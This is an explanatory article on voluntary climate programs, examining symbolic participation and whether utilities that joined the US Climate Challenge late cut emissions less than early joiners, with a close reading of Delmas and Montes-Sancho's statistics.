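# Early and late joiners in voluntary climate programs, and symbolic participation

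## What voluntary climate programs ask of firms, and what symbolic participation means

In a voluntary climate program, firms promise a public body or an industry association to cut greenhouse gas emissions by more than the law requires. In most programs, a firm that joins and then misses its target pays no fine. Governments have used voluntary programs for toxic chemicals, household waste and energy use since the 1980s, and researchers have long argued over whether members behave any differently from firms that never signed. Part of that argument concerns timing, because firms that sign at the launch may behave differently from those that join later.

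In *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, Delmas and Terlaak (2001) sort voluntary environmental agreements into two main kinds. In a negotiated agreement, regulators and firms bargain over the target. In a public voluntary program, the regulator writes the basic terms, firms decide whether to accept them, and those that join typically set their own targets. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) add commitments that firms or trade associations draw up without government input. They estimate that there are perhaps 200 voluntary environmental programs in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union.

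Firms can decline to join any of these programs, which separates them from ordinary regulation. Pollution taxes and compulsory markets in emission permits are therefore not voluntary programs, though economists often call both "incentive-based". Inaraja Vera (2025) points out in *Voluntary Regulation* that a firm in a compulsory permit market must take part and faces penalties if it emits more than its permits cover.

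Voluntary programs often require little of members once they have signed. *Voluntary agreements* (2007), part of an assessment report by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, cites a review of 61 programs, most of them American. Two thirds did not require members to set environmental targets and show that they had met them, and almost half had no monitoring requirements. Programs can also fail to enforce even modest requirements. WasteWise, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) program to reduce municipal waste, required members to report their progress every year, but Delmas and Terlaak found that only 20 percent did.

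### What each side hopes to gain

Firms join partly for recognition. A regulator's award or label gives customers information they could not easily check themselves, and it implies at least some official endorsement. In one survey, for example, 80 percent of consumers knew the EPA's Energy Star logo for efficient equipment, and 43 percent of those had used it when choosing a product.

Some voluntary programs offer firms regulatory flexibility, which can be worth more to them than publicity. Under Project XL, the EPA simplified permits for firms that promised better environmental results than existing standards produced. Intel got a single cap on air emissions for a whole facility instead of separate limits for each source. According to Delmas and Terlaak, the single cap spared Intel 30 to 50 permit reviews a year and millions of dollars in production delays.

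For firms, the largest benefit of a voluntary program is often avoiding a new law. In 1995 German industry associations promised to lower their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by 20 percent from the 1990 level by 2005, and the government signaled that it would hold off on an energy tax. The associations had already bargained the target down from 25 percent. Some of them, including the paper manufacturers, then took on shares of the target that they met far ahead of schedule, which hurt the agreement's credibility.

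Voluntary programs appeal to governments because they are quick, inexpensive and meet little opposition. An agency can often set one up by administrative action, without legislation. The EPA's first voluntary program, 33/50, invited companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. According to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, it grew out of interest in a quick and relatively noncontroversial approach. Still, the EPA spent about $352 million on its voluntary programs in 2006, Coglianese and Nash report.

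Governments sometimes use persuasion because they have no better tool. According to Inaraja Vera, it makes sense when legislators will not pass a mandate, regulators lack the information to enforce one, or courts might strike it down or require compensation. His example is American climate policy. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the EPA authority to use certain mandatory tools against emissions from existing power plants. Six weeks later Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which pays firms to adopt clean technology rather than ordering them to.

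Economists have disagreed about how to interpret voluntary agreements. Earlier models treated them as a cheaper, better substitute that firms accept because they fear clumsy regulation. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, built a more general model in which the agreement may instead be a weak tool that governments use when political opposition has ruled out a tax. The difference affects what members can be expected to do. Coglianese and Nash conclude that the most effective programs depend on community pressure and a real threat of regulation, but a program that exists because regulation is politically impossible lacks that threat. Inaraja Vera, however, argues that voluntary programs are typically most useful where no other form of regulation is feasible, and that a looming mandate can sometimes discourage firms from joining.

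### Three responses to an invitation

When an industry avoids regulation, every firm in it benefits, including those that did nothing to help. Benefiting from others' efforts without contributing is called free riding, and the economist Mancur Olson made it the center of his theory of collective action in 1965. He argued that firms will contribute to a shared benefit only if contributors also receive some private reward. In his theory, each firm either takes part or free rides.

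Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, argue that voluntary programs open up another. A firm can stay out. It can join and improve its performance, which they call substantive cooperation. Or it can join without improving, which they call symbolic cooperation. ("Participation" means the same thing here as their "cooperation".)

They make the argument in words, but simple algebra shows why Olson's two options are incomplete. Let B be the value to each firm of the industry avoiding regulation, R the value of being recognized as a member, s the cost of signing and filing reports, and C the cost of cutting emissions further than the firm would have done anyway. Suppose that one firm's cuts barely change the odds of regulation, and that nobody checks whether members make these cuts.

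| Response | What the firm ends up with |
| --- | --- |
| Stay out | B |
| Join and improve | B + R − s − C |
| Join without improving | B + R − s |

A firm that joins without improving saves C, the full cost of improving. It also does better than it would by staying out, as long as recognition is worth more than the paperwork. In Olson's scheme the private reward, R, goes to firms that contribute, but a program without checks gives it to any firm that signs. A reward meant to encourage emission cuts may therefore only encourage firms to sign up. A symbolic member is still a free rider in the ordinary sense, though it also gets recognition for joining.

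These assumptions imply that no firm would make extra cuts, but some firms clearly do, so at least one assumption must be wrong for those firms. Cuts that save fuel can save more money than they cost, which makes C negative. A very large firm may believe that its own record will sway legislators. A firm that regulators or campaigners watch closely may lose R if it fails to deliver. Firms differ in these ways, so a single program can include both firms that make extra cuts and firms that don't.

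The cost of joining also varies. One study put the average cost of working out a Project XL agreement at $516,187 per firm, and few companies would spend that much just for publicity. Public voluntary programs, whose terms the regulator has already written, are much cheaper to join, which makes symbolic participation easier.

### Legitimacy, decoupling and selection

R includes advertising, but much of it is legitimacy, the belief among regulators, peers and the public that a firm's conduct is proper. A café that displays a hygiene certificate has legitimacy in this sense, because customers who have never seen the kitchen assume it is clean. Sociologists who study organizations have long noticed that such signals can confer legitimacy whatever the organization actually does. One of them, quoted by Delmas and Montes-Sancho, wrote that "the appearance rather than the fact of conformity" is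 often presumed to be enough. Investors seem to respond to appearances too. Share prices rose when companies announced long-term incentive plans for executives, even when the companies never put the plans into effect.

Decoupling is the gap between a policy that an organization formally adopts and what it does. The term goes back to work by John Meyer and Brian Rowan in 1977. For example, a manager might sign a written rule against sending email after six o'clock, then send three messages that night. In a corporate case, the charity Christian Aid reported in 2004 that laborers for British American Tobacco in Brazil and Kenya worked without protective clothing, despite the company's formal health and safety policies.

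To tell whether members of a program have decoupled their promises from their practice, researchers have to compare them with firms that did not join. But they can mistake selection, meaning differences between the two groups that existed before anyone joined, for an effect of joining. For example, people who take an advanced driving course may have fewer accidents afterwards because careful drivers are the ones who sign up. The IPCC describes the same problem with voluntary agreements. The best performers often join, nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise, and studies that ignore this can make a program look better than it is.

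The bias can also make an effective program look ineffective if the most polluting firms join. Delmas and Montes-Sancho review studies in which firms with good records joined to publicize them, and others in which firms with poor records joined because they were under more pressure.

### Why "symbolic" does not mean deceitful

Delmas and Montes-Sancho call participation in a program symbolic when members do not improve their environmental performance significantly more than non-members do. The definition does not depend on the members' intent, and participation can count as symbolic even when members improve, if non-members improve about as much.

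Suppose a utility promises to cut its emissions from 0.70 to 0.65 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity generated over five years, and does so. If comparable utilities outside the program also cut theirs by 0.05, perhaps because gas became cheaper than coal, then the member kept its promise but its participation was still symbolic, because the program led to no additional reduction.

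Researchers may also find no gap between members and non-members because the program helped both. Lyon and Maxwell (2007), in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, observe that the know-how a program provides is likely to reach firms outside it. This is a serious objection to reading every null result as evidence of empty promises. It has less force where a program offered only a logo, because there was little know-how to spread.

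"Not significantly more" means that the researchers could not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing there was none, especially when the group is small. The finding also describes a group's average, so it can't show that any one company's participation was symbolic.

A real gap between a company's promises and its practice can develop without anyone planning it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied how such gaps arise inside companies. They chose 17 multinationals in seven sectors and matched them in pairs and threes by industry and size, so that each set had at least one firm that carried out its social responsibility policies and at least one that mostly just announced them. They then interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and union representatives.

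"Faking It or Muddling Through?" identifies two routes to decoupling, a gap between stated policy and practice, in companies where managers in different parts of the firm responded without central coordination. When outsiders could not see what went on inside the firm, managers tended to choose the gap deliberately, depending on where they thought their interests lay ("faking it"). When outsiders wanted incompatible things and managers disagreed about what was expected, the gap emerged from many local decisions whose combined effect nobody had considered ("muddling through").

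A climate program could easily combine both conditions, with self-reported results that few people check and regulators, shareholders and customers who want different things. But the interviews were about corporate responsibility in general, and because the researchers chose their firms to include decouplers, the study can't show how common either route is. It does establish that either route can lead to the same poor record, so emissions data alone can't show which one a firm took.

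*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a systematic review, deals with another innocent possibility, in which organizations invest substantial resources in a policy and still miss its goal. For example, a utility might spend heavily on persuading customers to insulate their homes and find that its power stations emit as much per megawatt-hour as before. That would not be pretence, but it would look the same as pretence on a measure of emissions per unit of electricity.

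### Two American programs and a question about timing

Most of the evidence below on climate pledges comes from two American programs. The US Department of Energy and the electric utilities' trade associations set up the Climate Challenge in the mid-1990s, and utilities signed individual pledges to limit greenhouse gases by 2000. The Department said that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". The EPA ran the second program, Climate Leaders, in the 2000s. Companies from many industries joined and agreed to measure their emissions, set a reduction target and report to the agency each year.

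Agencies often announce how many firms have signed. Coglianese and Nash treat a program's effect as depending on both the number of members and the average change each one makes, and a count of signatures measures only the first. Suppose fifty firms join at the start and each cuts its emissions by 4 percent more than it otherwise would have, then fifty more join later and cut nothing extra. Membership doubles, but the average effect halves and the total reduction stays the same.

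An agency can't know in advance which members will cut emissions, and emissions figures take years to become available. But it knows from the start when each firm signed, so a useful question is whether that date predicts what the firm does later.

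## What the Climate Challenge study measured and found

The Climate Challenge suits a study of when companies join because it had a clear opening day. In March 1995 the US Department of Energy held a signing ceremony with Vice President Al Gore and other senior officials, and utilities could still join for several years afterwards. Only about half of the country's investor-owned utilities ever joined. Researchers can compare utilities that signed at the ceremony with those that signed later and those that never signed.

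### How the program worked

The Climate Challenge program followed the Clinton administration's failure to get an energy tax through Congress in 1993. President Clinton had promised to bring US greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000. His administration was also looking into tradable emission permits, which worried the utilities because generating electricity produced about 40 percent of the country's carbon dioxide. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for shareholder-owned utilities, helped create the Climate Challenge as an alternative. The institute's president, Tom Kuhn, said in 1996 that the industry would keep such programs going "while opposing government and international mandates".

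The Department and the utilities' national associations signed a general memorandum on Earth Day 1994. Each participating utility then signed its own agreement to reduce, avoid or sequester greenhouse gases (sequestering means storing carbon, for example in new forests), to report on its progress every year, and to discuss that progress with the Department from time to time.

Each utility also chose what to commit to. Heo, Krutilla and Good (2009), in *Can Voluntary Environmental Program Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, list six options. A utility could promise to:

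- cut its emissions by a stated amount below their 1990 level by 2000
- return them to the 1990 level by 2000
- reach a stated level of emissions per kilowatt-hour generated or sold
- cut emissions by, or to, some other stated amount
- carry out or pay for particular projects
- contribute to particular industry initiatives

A utility had to carry out only one option to keep its promise, so it could pay into an industry forestry fund while its own power stations emitted more each year.

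The Department reviewed the annual reports, which the utilities wrote themselves, but it did not penalize utilities that missed their commitments. Any utility could leave at any time, "without penalty and without being subject to remedies at law or equity". According to Heo and colleagues, Congress also restricted the program's funding, which made it hard for the Department to meet its own obligations under the agreements.

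The first 13 utilities to sign were all publicly owned. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Utilities Volunteer to Clear the Air* (1995) reported that together they pledged to cut 2.5 million metric tons by 2000. The Department had 124 agreements by the end of the program. Utilities signed only 18 of these after the launch: seven in late 1995, one in 1996, eight in 1997 and two in 1998. A single agreement could cover several utilities with the same parent company, so more than 650 utilities participated.

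### What the utilities pledged and what they emitted

In October 1996 the Department announced that members' pledges for 2000 added up to more than 44 million metric tons of carbon equivalent, counting emissions avoided or sequestered as well as cuts. This equaled 45 percent of all the cuts that the United States had pledged at the 1992 world environmental summit. The total is equivalent to about 178 million short tons of carbon dioxide, the unit used in the figures that follow.

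The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, later compared claims like this with the industry's emissions. According to its *Reported “Reductions,” Rising Emissions* (2001), electric companies reported reductions of 136 million tons for 1999 through a federal registry that Climate Challenge members had agreed to use. But the industry emitted 420 million tons more in 1999 than in 1990, an increase of 20 percent.

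Companies could report reductions while their emissions rose because they chose what to compare themselves with. Texas Utilities, for example, claimed a reduction of 19.4 million tons for running its Comanche Peak nuclear plant, assuming it would otherwise have built and run plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal. Florida Power and Light built gas-fired plants, which added to its emissions, but reported a reduction because coal-fired plants would have added more. Running nuclear plants accounted for 70 percent of the reductions the industry reported for 1999, and work that companies themselves described as routine maintenance accounted for about 10 percent.

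NRDC reviewed more than a quarter of the agreements and found only four in which a company promised to bring its total emissions back to the 1990 level or lower. Emissions at one of the four, Cinergy, were 40 percent above that level by 1998. Niagara Mohawk's emissions fell, but only because New York's restructuring of the industry required it to sell its power plants. The Salt River Project did not report company-wide figures. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District had promised a 30 percent cut and had reached 21 percent by 1999, mostly by buying less coal-fired electricity.

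NRDC wanted mandatory limits, and its main comparison, with 1990, can't show whether the program worked, because demand for electricity grew during the 1990s and emissions might have risen even more without the Climate Challenge. NRDC addressed this objection by looking at emissions per kilowatt-hour, which fell by less than 2 percent between 1990 and 1999. If all the reported reductions had been real and due to the program, emissions per kilowatt-hour would have risen by 3.5 percent without it, which NRDC thought unlikely. Such a rise was possible, though, because deregulation in the late 1990s pushed utilities to cut costs, and Heo and colleagues point out that utilities could do this by burning more cheap coal.

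An article from the law firm Hogan Lovells was more favorable, calling the program a success "by some measures" and citing the emission-cutting projects that dozens of utilities had carried out. These projects have the same problem as the reported reductions, since nobody knows how many of them the utilities would have done anyway. Comparing members with utilities that didn't join is a better way to judge the program's effect.

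### An early comparison with non-members

Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000), in *Voluntary behavior by electric utilities*, compared changes in emissions between Climate Challenge members and non-members for the years 1995 to 1997. They studied large utilities east of the Rocky Mountains. Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe the sample as the top 50, while Heo and colleagues give it as 41. Members did not reduce their emissions significantly more than non-members did, and utilities that had pledged larger cuts increased their emissions more than non-members did.

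Welch and his co-authors urged caution about these results, partly because they covered only the first two years. Two years is a short time to replace equipment or build a new plant. It was also too early to learn much about late joiners, because utilities had signed only eight of the 18 late agreements by the end of 1996.

### Who was in the later study

Delmas and Montes-Sancho followed the program through 2000 and separated members by the date they joined. Their sample contains 132 large investor-owned utilities, which emitted 75 percent of the electricity sector's carbon dioxide between 1995 and 2000. Of these, 62 were early joiners that signed at the March 1995 ceremony, 21 were late joiners that signed between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 never joined. The sample excludes small utilities and the 13 public utilities that signed first.

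Utilities signed only 18 agreements after the ceremony, and one agreement could cover several utilities, so the 21 late joiners represent at most 18 separate decisions to join.

The study's outcome measure is the emission rate, which is a utility's carbon dioxide emissions in a year divided by the electricity it generated that year. This avoids penalizing a utility for growing, but it also lets a utility do well in the study while its total emissions rise. The researchers had 638 observations from 1996 to 2000, with up to five years of data for each utility.

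### The two stages

Delmas and Montes-Sancho worked in two stages because comparing the average emission rates of members and non-members would not correct for selection.

In the first stage, they estimated how likely each utility was to stay out, join late or join early, given its circumstances in the previous year. These included political pressure in the states where it operated, its membership of the trade association, its size and its spending on air pollution controls. The model gives each utility a score S for each of the three outcomes, which is a weighted sum of those circumstances, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

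P(early) = exp(S early) / [exp(S out) + exp(S late) + exp(S early)]

The formulas for P(late) and P(out) are the same except for the score in the numerator. "Exp" is the exponential function, which makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the three probabilities add up to one. Suppose a utility scores 0 for staying out, −1 for joining late and 1 for joining early. The exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 2.72, which add up to 4.09, so the model's probabilities are 24 percent for staying out, 9 percent for joining late and 67 percent for joining early.

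A simpler version of the model, which predicts only whether a utility was a member, classified 76 percent of the observations correctly. Calling every utility a member would have been right about 60 percent of the time, so the utilities' circumstances help predict who joined but leave a good deal unexplained.

In the second stage, the researchers related those probabilities to the emission rate:

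Emission rate = constant + α × P(late) + η × P(early) + γ × X + error

X stands for other things that affect emissions, such as the share of a utility's electricity that came from fossil fuels, the age of its generating units, its mergers and the calendar year. The coefficients α and η are the main results. Staying out is the baseline, so a negative η means that utilities with a higher probability of joining early had lower emission rates than otherwise similar utilities with a higher probability of staying out. To test the program as a whole, the researchers replaced the two probabilities with a single probability of being a member.

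The study used each utility's predicted probability of signing, even though the researchers knew which utilities had signed. A utility might have signed because it already planned to close a coal plant, and its emissions would then have fallen with or without the program. A prediction based on the utility's general circumstances is meant to exclude such private reasons, though how well it does so is open to dispute.

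Under this method, each coefficient is the estimated difference in emission rates between a utility with a 100 percent predicted chance of joining (early or late) and one with no predicted chance of joining. Few real utilities are at either extreme. For two utilities with 70 and 30 percent predicted chances of joining early, the estimated difference would be 0.4 × η.

### The results

The researchers preferred a random-effects version of the second stage, which allows for the five observations of one utility not being independent. The table gives its results in tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The standard error measures how much an estimate might vary by chance, and the last column, calculated here from the other two, shows roughly which values are consistent with the data.

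| Group, compared with non-members | Coefficient | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All participants | −0.055 | 0.152 | −0.35 to 0.24 |
| Early joiners | −0.486 | 0.180 | −0.84 to −0.13 |
| Late joiners | 0.194 | 0.223 | −0.24 to 0.63 |

By convention, researchers call an estimate statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The early joiners' coefficient is 2.7 times its standard error, while the other two coefficients are well below twice theirs. So the study found lower emission rates among early joiners, but no detectable difference for late joiners or for members as a whole.

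The pattern holds without the random-effects method. In a simpler calculation that pools all the observations, the early joiners' coefficient is −0.544 and the other two are again not significant. The pattern also appears in an earlier working paper, subtitled *Are Late Joiners the Free Riders?*, in which Delmas and Montes-Sancho used a different outcome, the change in a utility's emission rate from one year to the next. The coefficient there was −0.252 for early joiners (standard error 0.121) and 0.056 for late joiners (standard error 0.111). The two versions use nearly the same utilities, so their agreement is more a check on the method than new evidence.

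The result for all participants is hard to reconcile with the result for early joiners. Delmas and Montes-Sancho write that once late joiners are included, the program does not seem to have been effective. But early joiners made up 62 of the 83 members. Averaging the two groups' coefficients in proportion to their numbers gives about −0.31, well below the −0.055 that the study found for all participants. For the average to be −0.055, the 21 late joiners' emission rates would have had to be about 1.2 tons per megawatt-hour above those of comparable non-members, which is more than the average coal-fired plant emitted per megawatt-hour in 1999.

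Both estimates could still be right, because they come from different first-stage models and −0.31 is within the range for all participants. But the mismatch suggests that weak performance by late joiners can't be the only reason the study found no overall effect. The simplest alternative explanation is that the estimates are imprecise.

### What "not significant" means for the late joiners

Delmas and Montes-Sancho call the late joiners' participation symbolic because of this null result, which is based on only 21 utilities. Because the standard error was 0.223, the estimated gap would have had to be about 0.44 tons per megawatt-hour to be significant. The average emission rate for the whole US electric industry was 0.69, so the study would probably not have detected a substantial cut of one-fifth in late joiners' rates.

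The late joiners' coefficient of 0.194 is also too imprecise to show whether they emitted more or less per megawatt-hour than comparable non-members. The positive estimate would mean that they emitted more, but the range extends from a reduction of 0.24 tons to a large increase.

The data count against the idea that late joiners did as well as early joiners appear to have done, because the early joiners' coefficient of −0.486 is well outside the late joiners' range. But one group's result can be significant and the other's not even when the gap between them could easily be chance, so showing that the groups differ requires comparing them directly. Delmas and Montes-Sancho compared each group's emissions with those of non-members and did not report a direct test of early against late joiners. A rough calculation puts the difference at 0.68 tons. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated,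 the standard error is about 0.29 and the difference would be significant.

The study offers fairly good evidence that early and late joiners had different emission rates after adjusting for other factors, but much weaker evidence that late joiners did nothing.

### A reduction of 14 percent or 70 percent

Delmas and Montes-Sancho illustrate the size of the early joiners' result with a hypothetical early joiner that emitted 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996, the industry average. Subtracting the coefficient of 0.486 leaves 0.204 tons in 2000. They describe this as "a relative decrease of 14.1 percent", compared with 1.6 percent for all participants.

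But a fall from 0.69 to 0.204 is a fall of 70 percent. The 14.1 percent is probably a yearly figure, since 70.4 divided by five is 14.1. The 1.6 percent for all participants fits too, since 0.055 is 8 percent of 0.69, and 8 divided by five is 1.6. This is an inference, because the published paper does not mention dividing by five, but the working paper supports it. Its example is a fall from 0.67 tons in 1995 to 0.418 in 2000, or 37.6 percent, which Delmas and Montes-Sancho call a decrease of 7.5 percent "per year". The words "per year" seem to have been dropped before publication.

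Quoting the 14.1 percent as the total reduction understates the effect estimated in the model by a factor of about five. But the 70 percent figure isn't believable as a description of what a typical early joiner did.

One reason is that the utility in the example could not physically have reached 0.204 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The example holds everything else constant, including the share of electricity generated from fossil fuels, which averaged 78 percent in the sample. According to government figures that NRDC cites, the average gas-fired plant emitted 1,321 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1999, or 0.66 tons. At that rate, a utility with a 78 percent fossil share would still have emitted about 0.51 tons per megawatt-hour even if gas were the only fossil fuel it burned.

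The national figures are also evidence that early joiners did not typically cut their emission rates by 70 percent. Participating companies accounted for well over half of the industry's emissions in 1990, and most of the agreements dated from the launch, so cuts that large would have sharply lowered the national rate, which had barely moved by 1999.

The coefficient measures the gap between a utility certain to join early and one certain to stay out, over the whole period from 1996 to 2000. The example probably goes wrong by treating it as a reduction over time at one utility. The example also leaves out the model's separate effect for each year, which for 2000 adds 0.237 tons to every utility's rate compared with 1996. The sign of the early joiners' result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

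Heo and colleagues also estimated the program's effect in a draft paper. They followed 358 investor-owned power plants from 1990 to 2006 and compared each plant's emissions before, during and after the program. During the program, plants whose owners had joined emitted an estimated 44 pounds less per megawatt-hour than they otherwise would have. That is about 2 percent of the average plant's emissions, and it was not statistically significant. After the program ended, the estimated reduction grew to 67 pounds, or about 3 percent, and was significant. The researchers suggest that investments made during the program may have taken time to reduce emissions, although growing public concern about climate change could also explain the later improvement.

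The Climate Challenge study did not separate early from late joiners, but since most members joined early, a large cut by that group should have shown up in the average. The early joiners' coefficient in the other study equals 972 pounds per megawatt-hour, more than 20 times the Climate Challenge study's estimate for plants during the program.

The two studies measure slightly different things. Heo and colleagues included only plants that burned fossil fuel, so they could not detect a utility lowering its company-wide rate by getting more electricity from its nuclear plants. Members achieved most of their reported reductions this way, but many utilities outside the program were also getting more electricity from their nuclear plants in those years because it was profitable.

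## Why some utilities joined at the start and others waited

Compared with utilities that signed later, those that signed at the March 1995 ceremony faced more political pressure, had closer ties to their trade association and spent more on controlling air pollution. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found these differences in the first stage of their study, where they modeled the decision to join.

### How early and late joiners differed

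Members of the Edison Electric Institute had about 2.2 times the odds of joining early rather than late, compared with similar utilities outside the institute. The odds are the chance that a utility joined early divided by the chance that it joined late. The exponential of a first-stage coefficient is the number that multiplies these odds when a characteristic rises by one unit. The coefficient for institute membership is 0.790, and exp(0.790) is about 2.2.

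The 2.2 multiplies their odds of joining early, not their probability. The sample has 62 early joiners and 21 late ones, so a typical participant's odds of having joined early were about 3 to 1, or a 75 percent chance. Multiplying those odds by 2.2 gives 6.6 to 1, or an 87 percent chance.

The table shows the main results. The figures in the odds column were calculated for this report from the published coefficients. For characteristics measured on a scale, they show the effect of a difference of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much utilities vary.

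| Characteristic | Early compared with late joiners (standard error) | Odds of joining early rather than late multiply by | Late joiners compared with utilities that stayed out (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental voting record of the state's members of Congress | 0.019 (0.007) | 1.5 | −0.004 (0.007) |
| Regulatory expenses | 0.126 (0.052) | 1.5 | −0.048 (0.053) |
| Trade association membership | 0.790 (0.364) | 2.2 | 0.090 (0.327) |
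| Visibility | 1.233 (0.430) | 3.4 | −0.189 (0.390) |
| Investment in air pollution controls | 0.155 (0.025) | 2.2 | −0.072 (0.024) |
| Number of subsidiaries | 0.500 (0.087) | 3.3 | 0.385 (0.115) |
| Share of electricity from fossil fuels | 0.014 (0.006) | 1.3 | −0.015 (0.006) |

The voting record is a score from 0 to 100 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members of Congress. Regulatory expenses are what a utility spent on cases before regulators, a sign of how much it depended on those regulators. A utility counted as visible if it was one of a state's four largest sellers to households, businesses or industry.

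On the first four measures, late joiners did not differ significantly from utilities that never joined. But they had spent less on air pollution controls than either those utilities or the early joiners. Among otherwise similar utilities, investing one standard deviation more was associated with about 30 percent lower odds of joining late rather than never joining.

Sierra Club membership in a utility's state, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment, did not predict whether or when the utility joined. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that utilities were mostly trying to prevent regulation and cared less about pleasing environmental groups, which may have been suspicious of the program. Efficient utilities were more likely to join than inefficient ones, but efficiency did not predict whether they joined early or late.

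The odds estimates are imprecise. The data are consistent with a multiplier from about 1.5 to 8 for visibility and from about 1.1 to 4.5 for trade association membership. Even these ranges may be too narrow, because the model's 638 yearly observations come from 132 utilities that each decided at most once whether to join, and Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe no correction for this in the first stage.

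The investment measure also has two weaknesses as evidence that early joiners were already greener. First, it covers equipment such as scrubbers and smokestacks, along with the cost of switching to low-sulfur fuel. Utilities spent money on these mainly to deal with soot and sulfur, so a utility could spend heavily and do nothing about carbon dioxide. Second, the figures run from 1994 to 1998, with each year's status matched to the previous year's spending, so much of the "earlier" investment took place after the March 1995 ceremony.

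### What early joiners stood to gain

A utility whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws had more reason to expect new regulation. It also most needed to persuade those politicians, and joining could show them that emissions might fall without a law. Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue that utilities in this position had to join early, because companies find it harder to influence an issue once the public is paying close attention to it.

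Early joiners could also shape the program. They spent more than a year negotiating with the Department of Energy over the program's general rules and the items in their own agreements. A utility that signed in 1997 had to accept general rules others had written. Trade association members probably heard about the negotiations first, and they met their peers regularly, which would have made it awkward to refuse to join. They also paid substantial fees to belong to the association, so many presumably already agreed with its politics.

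Utilities that had already cut their emissions had a further reason to sign quickly. The Department had suggested that cuts recorded under the Climate Challenge might count toward future requirements. Without such credit, a utility that cut early could face a stricter limit than one that waited. Suppose two utilities each emitted 100 tons in 1990, and only one of them cut its emissions, to 90 tons by 2000. If a new law then required every utility to emit 10 percent less than it did in 2000, the utility that cut early would have to reach 81 tons, while the other could still emit 90.

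This motive is in tension with the wish to avoid regulation. Thomas Lyon, one of the two economists who had modeled voluntary agreements as a weak substitute for a tax, pointed out in the magazine Regulation (2003) that credits for early cuts have value only if mandatory limits arrive, so companies that expect the credits have a reason to favor regulation. A utility could still have had both motives. Its membership might help to prevent a law, and if Congress passed one anyway, its recorded cuts might be worth something. Lyon also warned that companies have an incentive to claim credit for reductions they would have made anyway, so a utility that joined to record its past cuts may not have planned any new ones.

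Some companies may even want their competitors to face costs that they have already paid themselves. Lyon describes how DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, volunteered in 1988 to stop making them after new evidence linked them to damage to the ozone layer. The offer showed regulators that a phase-out was affordable, and governments then tightened the international limits. DuPont gained the most because it was well ahead in developing substitutes. Early joiners of the Climate Challenge could not impose costs on anyone so directly, but they could make the utilities that stayed out look bad.

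It is unclear how much the threat of regulation explains why some utilities joined early. According to Lyon, industries tend to regulate themselves when they face a strong threat of regulation, but American agencies usually set up voluntary programs when there is no such threat. The Clinton administration's proposed energy tax had failed nearly two years before the signing ceremony.

In the first-stage results, utilities facing greener members of Congress were more likely to join early. They may have feared future laws or simply wanted to stay on good terms with those politicians, and the results fit either motive. Delmas and Montes-Sancho also did not test whether the program made regulation any less likely.

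### Why a utility might join later

By the end of 1995, staying out of the Climate Challenge had begun to draw public criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a nonprofit, named Virginia Power among the country's worst polluting companies and criticized it for not joining the program and for having no formal environmental policy. The company could have answered both complaints by joining and writing a policy, without cutting its emissions.

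A late joiner could also improve its reputation by appearing on the same list as utilities with better records. The benefit was greatest for utilities that had done little themselves, which fits the low investment in pollution controls among late joiners. But these utilities would have found it expensive to do more than sign, because the first steps in cutting pollution usually require the most new equipment and the biggest changes in procedure.

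Late joiners may also have thought their own contribution hardly mattered. After the Department announced members' combined pledges in October 1996, a utility that was thinking of joining could assume the program would look successful whatever that utility did. It could also expect less scrutiny, since journalists tend to move on to other subjects.

This explanation cannot account for all 18 late agreements, because seven of them date from the end of 1995, almost a year before the announcement. Some of the seven may have come from utilities that meant to join at the start but took longer to settle their terms.

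The visibility result also counts against the idea that late joiners signed to escape criticism. Campaigners are more likely to single out large, well-known utilities, so this pressure should have made visible utilities more likely to join late than to stay out. The study found no sign of this. The result does not rule out the motive, because the estimate is imprecise and utilities with poor records may attract criticism whatever their size. But Delmas and Montes-Sancho only inferred the late joiners' motives from their circumstances and did not interview the managers who signed.

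### Efficiency first, legitimacy later

The idea that latecomers care more about appearances comes from older research on how organizations copy one another. In 1983 the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied American cities that adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. These rules tied hiring to merit instead of political favors. Before 1915, a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt them, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early adopters were trying to solve particular problems in how they were run. Later, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption, which suggested that cities were adopting the rules because other cities had and because a proper city was now expected to have them.

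Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, found a similar pattern in a sample of more than 2,700 American hospitals that used total quality management, a set of methods for reducing errors and improving routine work. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by using the standard version. A 2004 study of ISO 9000, an international quality standard, also found that the first companies to adopt it outperformed later adopters.

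An organization that wants efficiency has to change how it works, but one that wants legitimacy may get it from formal adoption alone. If latecomers mostly want legitimacy, as in this two-stage theory, symbolic participation, or decoupling, should be more common among them.

The Climate Challenge results partly fit that prediction, since early joiners had lower emission rates than comparable non-members and late joiners had no detectable advantage. But the results do not fit the two-stage theory's explanation, which is that early adopters are free of outside pressure and followers give in to it. Early joiners faced more pressure from politicians and had closer ties to their peers, while late joiners were similar on both measures to utilities that never joined.

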